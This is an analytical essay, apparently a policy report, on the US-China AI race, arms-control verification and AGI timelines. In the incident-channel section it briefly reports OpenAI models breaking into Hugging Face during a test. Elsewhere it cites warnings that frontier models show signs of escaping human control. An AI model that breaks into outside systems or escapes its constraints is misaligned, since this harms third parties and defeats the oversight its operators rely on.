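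The Chinese companies that do want AGI have much less money than their American rivals. One of them, Zhipu, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. China might still change course quickly if its leaders decided AGI was close, and a secret programme would leave little trace in published plans. The public evidence about what China has prioritised so far is therefore fairly strong, but it is a weaker guide to what China will do next.

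Americans began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this worry to seek government funding and oppose regulation. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed a Californian bill on safety testing on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

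A warning about a race with China can be true even if a company profits from it, and companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites the competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Transformer has a possible conflict of interest too, since its main funder also paid for research groups that helped shape American export controls. But its article makes a convincing case that American companies promoted the race well before there was good evidence that China was trying to reach AGI first.

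Talk of a race between nations could also help cause one. In 2025 the White House published a plan that began by announcing a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. American companies would still be racing one another if China dropped out, and the laboratories in Gan's model take dangerous risks even without a foreign rival.

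### Has competition weakened safety already?

Several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines had taken priority over safety. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both fit the models, but people who resign in protest are not a neutral sample, and OpenAI's clause doesn't prove that the company has weakened its safeguards.

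Anthropic is the clearest case, because caution was part of its reason for existing. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, and Gan's finding about one laboratory's restraint supports part of it. But the promise mattered most when competitors were continuing, which is the situation in which Anthropic dropped it. Every company in a race could also make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will stop first.

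AI companies have taken some precautions despite competition. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, though both had rivals close behind. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic aimed for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. That can work for risks that customers notice, such as a model deleting their files. It works less well for a small chance of catastrophe, because a customer who chooses the safer company bears the same risk as everyone else.

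In that essay, from September 2026, Amodei concludes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, Fudenberg and Koh report, while critics warned that government intervention could protect the established companies from competition. The essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). American supporters of racing also objected, with Leavy (2026) calling the plan a gift to China.

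OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not address the pace of AI development. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

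## Can rival states agree on limits?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The American lead is only months long, so a longer slowdown would need China's consent. In 2026 the two governments discussed AI at the highest level. They agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents, but announced no limit on AI itself.

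### What the presidents agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. Officials were discussing an AI safety protocol around that time, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lee thinks much of the interest in a protocol came from the release of Mythos Preview. Chinese officials first suspected hype, or an excuse to restrict their access. Later they worried that American firms could keep the best hacking tools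 to themselves while China's telephone networks and logistics stayed exposed. That worry gives Beijing a selfish reason to want rules on misuse, and this reason will probably last longer than goodwill.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

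Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments described the result in almost the same words, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

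According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry also said that the Chinese and US armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. This could matter as much as the AI channel, because the two sides would have to handle a drone malfunction in the South China Sea as a military incident before they could address it as an AI problem.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Trump told the leaders there that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. "So we oppose any form of robust regulation," he went on, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as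 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents' opening remarks at an hour-long private meeting were mostly about trade, Iran and their friendship. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Does the incident channel work yet?

Rival states probably cannot agree on limits. Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed to set up a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents and expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. As of 17 November,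 public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is also unclear which incidents would count. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government would have seen an attack from American computers. Someone could have called quickly to explain that it was an accident, but the caller would have had to reveal something about an unreleased model, and the Chinese official who answered would have had to believe the explanation.

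The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also recommend regular meetings. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. China suspended even these talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume for more than a year. Regular meetings can prevent misunderstandings in ordinary times, but neither country should count on them in a crisis over Taiwan.

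### What each government wants

Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. But his administration does restrict AI when it sees a threat. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in response to a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. It also tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump seems to object less to control over AI than to sharing that control with other countries.

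Chinese officials talk more about danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners would be. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and Lee expects China to write rules for AI agents while hurrying to deploy them.

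Each side can suspect the other of using safety concerns to hold it back. A country that is behind gains from any limit on the leader, so Americans have reason to doubt Xi's appeals. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises China for not setting out clear aims of its own, which has let the United States shape much of the agenda.

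Britain wants to involve more countries. In a statement from his office on 30 November, titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place for this because it includes both the United States and China. But after what Trump said in Shenzhen, the compact has little chance of American support unless it is voluntary. Countries could easily sign a voluntary promise of human oversight, but it would be hard to enforce.

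### Would a small Chinese lead be a disaster?

Amodei's rule about slowing down depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. He wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger for the United States". Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and, even if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

In *The Race to What?*, an essay in his newsletter on AI and education, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A better model does not produce drones by itself. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say what China could newly do to the United States and how long the advantage would last. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act first, perhaps against Taiwan.

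Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey China. This is a bit unfair, because Amodei's sentence covers both cases. Bauschard has the better argument on drones, which take time to build, but his argument on hacking is weaker. If he is mostly right, the United States could safely slow down by somewhat more than its lead, at least outside cyber operations.

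### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have made slightly more progress on weapons that choose their own targets. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

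Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. When the same forum failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, the governments that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons could also write their own treaty, but those three countries might again stay out.

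Rules requiring a person to approve a weapon's attacks would be hard to check. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step. Governments would have to rely mostly on training, legal reviews of new weapons and the prosecution of commanders who break the rules. Most of the laws of war work this way, and they do restrain some armies.

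### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Four differences between AI and nuclear weapons make it hard to write a similar treaty for AI.

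An inspector can count a submarine's 20 missile tubes, but nobody agrees on how to measure an AI model's ability, as the conflicting estimates of China's lag show. In July Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, expected the two countries to begin with something as basic as the definition of a frontier model.

AI has civilian uses as well as military ones. The chips that train a dangerous model can also be used to design medicines or run a bank's customer service. A strict limit on AI would therefore cost a country's economy far more than limits on warheads did, since scrapping a missile takes away nothing the economy needs.

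Inspectors can verify the destruction of a missile more easily than the deletion of an AI model, because models are easy to copy. A government can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a few hard drives in a safe.

Private companies own most AI, unlike missiles, which governments own. To keep a promise to China to limit AI, the American government would have to make several very rich companies obey it, and some would probably sue. The companies would also have to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets, and those inspectors might work for a country where the companies' competitors are based.

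### What could inspectors check?

Limits on computing power would be the easiest to verify, because the best models still need a great deal of it. Satellites can already find large data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could start with a fairly reliable total and check where each chip went. Meters on a site's power supply would show how heavily it was being used. They might also help distinguish training, which tends to draw steady power for weeks, from serving customers, whose demand rises and falls during the day, though an operator could disguise the pattern.

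Inspectors would be unable to find many other things, such as a new training method in a researcher's head, a stolen model on a disk or a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Without access to the computers, they also could not tell whether a large data centre was training a model for hospitals or one for cyberattacks.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out how inspectors could check large training runs without reading everything on the computers. In simplified form, the scheme has five steps:

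1. Chip makers report who buys each advanced chip, and inspectors check from time to time that the chips are where their owners say.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally records a short fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint identifies the model but does not reveal it.
3. The owner keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages.
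4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner to match each one to a declared run.
5. They repeat short stretches of that run on computers both sides trust. If they get the same result, the record is probably honest, and they can use it to check whether the run broke the agreed rules.

The fourth step works because nobody has to check every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the chips did forbidden work and inspectors test $n$ of them, their chance of finding at least one is about

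$$P = 1 - (1-f)^{n}$$

Testing a sample of chips catches large violations more reliably than small ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them. Inspectors who test 150 chips will catch the violation about 95% of the time. If the site secretly uses only 100 chips, the same inspection will catch it 14% of the time, and inspectors would need to test about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance.

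It also covers only the chips inspectors know about. The 2,000 or so chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 model are less than half a percent of the number ChinaTalk estimates smugglers have brought into China. Training today's best models takes many more, but a country could still do serious work in secret with an undeclared stockpile. The chips would also need tamper-resistant software, and China and the United States would be unlikely to trust each other's chips to report on them.

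A fixed limit on computing power would also become looser every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computing power needed for a given quality of model halved every eight months. If that continues, a limit left unchanged for two years would come to allow models that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could restart the argument.

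### A treaty that worked and one that failed

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but it had kept these missiles out of Europe for most of three decades.

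Rivals who deeply distrust each other can therefore accept intrusive inspections if the banned objects are large, easy to recognise and not essential to either side. The nearest equivalents in AI are the biggest training sites and the factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors at a chip factory's gate could do much the same job as those in Votkinsk. But the most important of these factories are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. The 1987 treaty also took six years to negotiate, including more than a year when the Soviet Union refused to meet.

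The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists agreements on biological and chemical weapons among the achievements of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. The convention helped make germ weapons disreputable, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

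The cheating was easy because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because they might expose the secrets of American drug companies. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason. If the United States and China promised, without inspections, not to let AI automate AI research, each would have to trust the other, because that work looks like ordinary programming.

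The two countries could draw on the missile treaty to limit the largest training runs, but that limit would do little about hacking tools or small models that run on a few chips. For those, they would still need their own defences and a staffed channel for discussing incidents.

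## How much depends on when advanced AI arrives?

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will pass some threshold. If forecasters give a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2035, then 2035 is their median, and they think a later date is as likely as an earlier one. The median is often later than the single most likely year, because delays could last for decades but AGI can't arrive in the past. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later.

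### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had barely changed its forecasts (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By November all the contributors thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The contributors' biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

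The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind, mainly because of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at founding new fields. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change improves training, which they can test. The argument is strong for small improvements that need little computing power to test, but weaker for choosing which experiment deserves months of a company's computing power.

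Ege Erdil, who has worked on explosive growth and is now at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he doubted that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips. Paul Christiano doubted in 2014 that a small group could outcompete the world, but he is now among the most worried, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

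| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
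| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

The 2027 and 2040 forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because they use different thresholds. Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%.

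Forecasts have moved a lot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. By November they thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Any plan that depends on knowing the year advanced AI will arrive is therefore fragile.

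The thresholds in the table don't specify which country crosses them, how far ahead that country is, or what it can do with the result. Separately, Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. In that case, the American lead could be close to zero even if the forecast date is exactly right.

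### The same date with different leads

Suppose the first country reaches AGI in January 2030, and each side's military needs three years to turn a new capability into a deployed weapon. The leader then has its weapon in January 2033.

If the lead is seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, the rival reaches AGI in August 2030. When the leader's weapon enters service, the rival is 29 months into its own 36-month programme, so the leader has the weapon to itself for seven months. If the lead is three years, the rival reaches AGI in the month the leader's weapon enters service and has no weapon of its own until 2036.

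The two militaries may also work at different speeds. In general,

$$\text{time alone} = L + F_{\text{rival}} - F_{\text{leader}}$$

where $L$ is the lead and $F$ is how long each side takes to field the weapon. If the rival needed only two years, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit, while a three-year lead would still leave the leader two years alone. The date of AGI does not appear in the formula. If AGI arrived in 2040 instead, every one of these intervals would be the same.

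Three years may be far too long an estimate for fielding software. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new ability to find software vulnerabilities, pick targets or coordinate drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking, which needs no new hardware, but a swarm also needs drones that can run the software. If each side takes one month to field a weapon, a seven-month lead still makes the leader the only side with it for seven months. But the rival would lack the AI behind the weapon for the first six of those months, so it would have much less chance to prepare than if fielding took three years.

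### The same lead at different speeds

Now suppose the lead is always seven months, and only the pace of progress varies. If capability doubles every $d$ months, the leader's AI is ahead of its rival's by a factor of

$$2^{7/d}$$

If AI capability doubles every twelve months, a country with a seven-month lead has AI 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every four months, the same lead makes its AI 3.4 times as capable, a gap that would require a 21-month lead at the slower pace.

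Both speeds are realistic. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but for newer models it doubled about every three and a half, according to *METR Time Horizons*. An AI seven months ahead of its rival would therefore have been able to complete tasks twice as long at the old pace and four times as long at the new one.

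An AI that can do tasks four times as long does not make a country four times as powerful, and test results can exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with company data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An error that affected both countries' models equally would not change the ratio between their task lengths. But Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI were growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so a seven-month lead would give a smaller advantage.

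Faster progress might also shorten the lead. In the model of falling costs described earlier, the same advantage in compute gives a lead less than half as long when costs fall fast as when they fall slowly. Faster progress therefore helps the leader if the rival is slow to learn the leader's methods, but much less if the rival only lacks chips.

### When the date does matter

If advanced AI arrives by 2028, the countries and companies that already have the most chips will probably build it. Almost all of the leading companies are American. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were getting about a third of the compute coming online this year.

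If AGI arrives in 2040, today's chips will be obsolete. China would have time to use its manufacturing and electricity, make more of its own chips, and spread AI through its economy. The United States would have the same time to build power stations and train engineers. Jeffrey Ding considers widespread adoption decisive, and because adoption takes decades, his argument gets stronger the later AGI arrives.

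Export controls are a clear example of a policy whose value depends on when advanced AI arrives. Anthropic argues for them on the assumption that transformative AI will exist by 2028. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and AI does a growing share of that research, so Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into a lasting lead. It calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity". If Anthropic is right, it matters little whether the controls also help China build a strong chip industry by 2035.

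In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. Nvidia had a financial interest in selling chips to China, but his concern is reasonable if the race lasts long enough for those companies to catch up.

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose China would have 30% as much AI compute as the United States if it could buy chips freely. Controls cut this to 15%, but they also encourage Chinese chipmakers, so China's share grows by 15% a year. It returns to 30% after

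$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.15} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

The controls help the United States if AGI arrives before China's share recovers and backfire if it arrives later. If that share grew by only 5% a year, it would take 14 years to recover.

The trend so far supports Anthropic's position. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. It also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, blocking those imports probably does not speed up that progress much. The controls therefore look likely to help if AGI arrives before about 2030, but their effect by 2040 is much less certain.

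CNAS takes no position on when AGI will arrive and recommends that the United States balance near-term and long-term bets on AI. This is sensible, but the bets compete for money. Training more engineers would make almost no difference if AGI arrives in 2027, but might matter more than anything else if it arrives in 2040.

Some choices depend less on the date. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, but they agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence.

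### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the result.

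Anthropic's own figures also suggest this. The company reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In a filing for its stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

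Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar to OpenAI's in 2024, so it could instead be the same one-off improvement arriving later. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on a large scale to make models reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration at the frontier to April 2024, when coding agents were not good enough to have caused it. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but the public data fit either explanation.

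Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements on a sample of the company's own code. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

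Such a change in pace can move a forecast by years. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

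The cause of the change is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, much of the sudden drop was catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this. Indexes of what finished models can do show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a note of 5 December, suggested this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

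AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic to some degree, but the evidence is too mixed to estimate a single speedup for the whole industry.

### Would this shorten the intermediate period or end it?

If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of progress, and AI doubles that pace and then holds it steady, the wait falls to five years. At 1.7 times the old pace, the speedup Lifland and colleagues think AI itself provides at Anthropic, the wait falls to just under six. Governments would have less time to prepare, but there would still be a long period in which AI changed economies and armies without its progress accelerating out of control.

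The period would end abruptly only if the pace kept rising. Suppose it is double the old pace now, and doubles again each time AI makes what used to be a year of progress. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and so on:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots < 1$$

Ten years of progress, or even a hundred, would then take less than one year. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

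A single doubling fits both cases, so we cannot yet tell them apart from the 2026 evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which slightly favours the second case, while Erdil's doubt about a fixed supply of chips favours the first. Davidson (2026) examines one reason for that doubt in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some new methods help only in very large training runs, so some past progress that looks like better software came from having more chips. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the progress. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, but wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

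Even if AI research led to an intelligence explosion, the leader would still need time to build whatever its AI designed. The intermediate period could end within weeks of the explosion for hacking, but it could last years longer for weapons that need factories.

### How competition changes the date

The date also depends on what countries and companies do. The AI Futures Project's and Christiano's forecasts both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Racing brings the date forward, because rivals buy more chips and release models sooner. In Gan's model, laboratories under a common limit on compute took almost four times as long as racing ones. Shortages delay it. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to slow progress, and a war over Taiwan could cut chip supplies much more suddenly.

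Companies could also agree to slow down. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

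A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed, so a one-year pause might delay advanced AI by much less than a year.

A pause can also change who reaches advanced AI first. If American companies had a seven-month lead and stopped for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, China would finish the year five months ahead. Chinese companies might slow down, though, because they learn a good deal from new American models and would have none to learn from during the pause.
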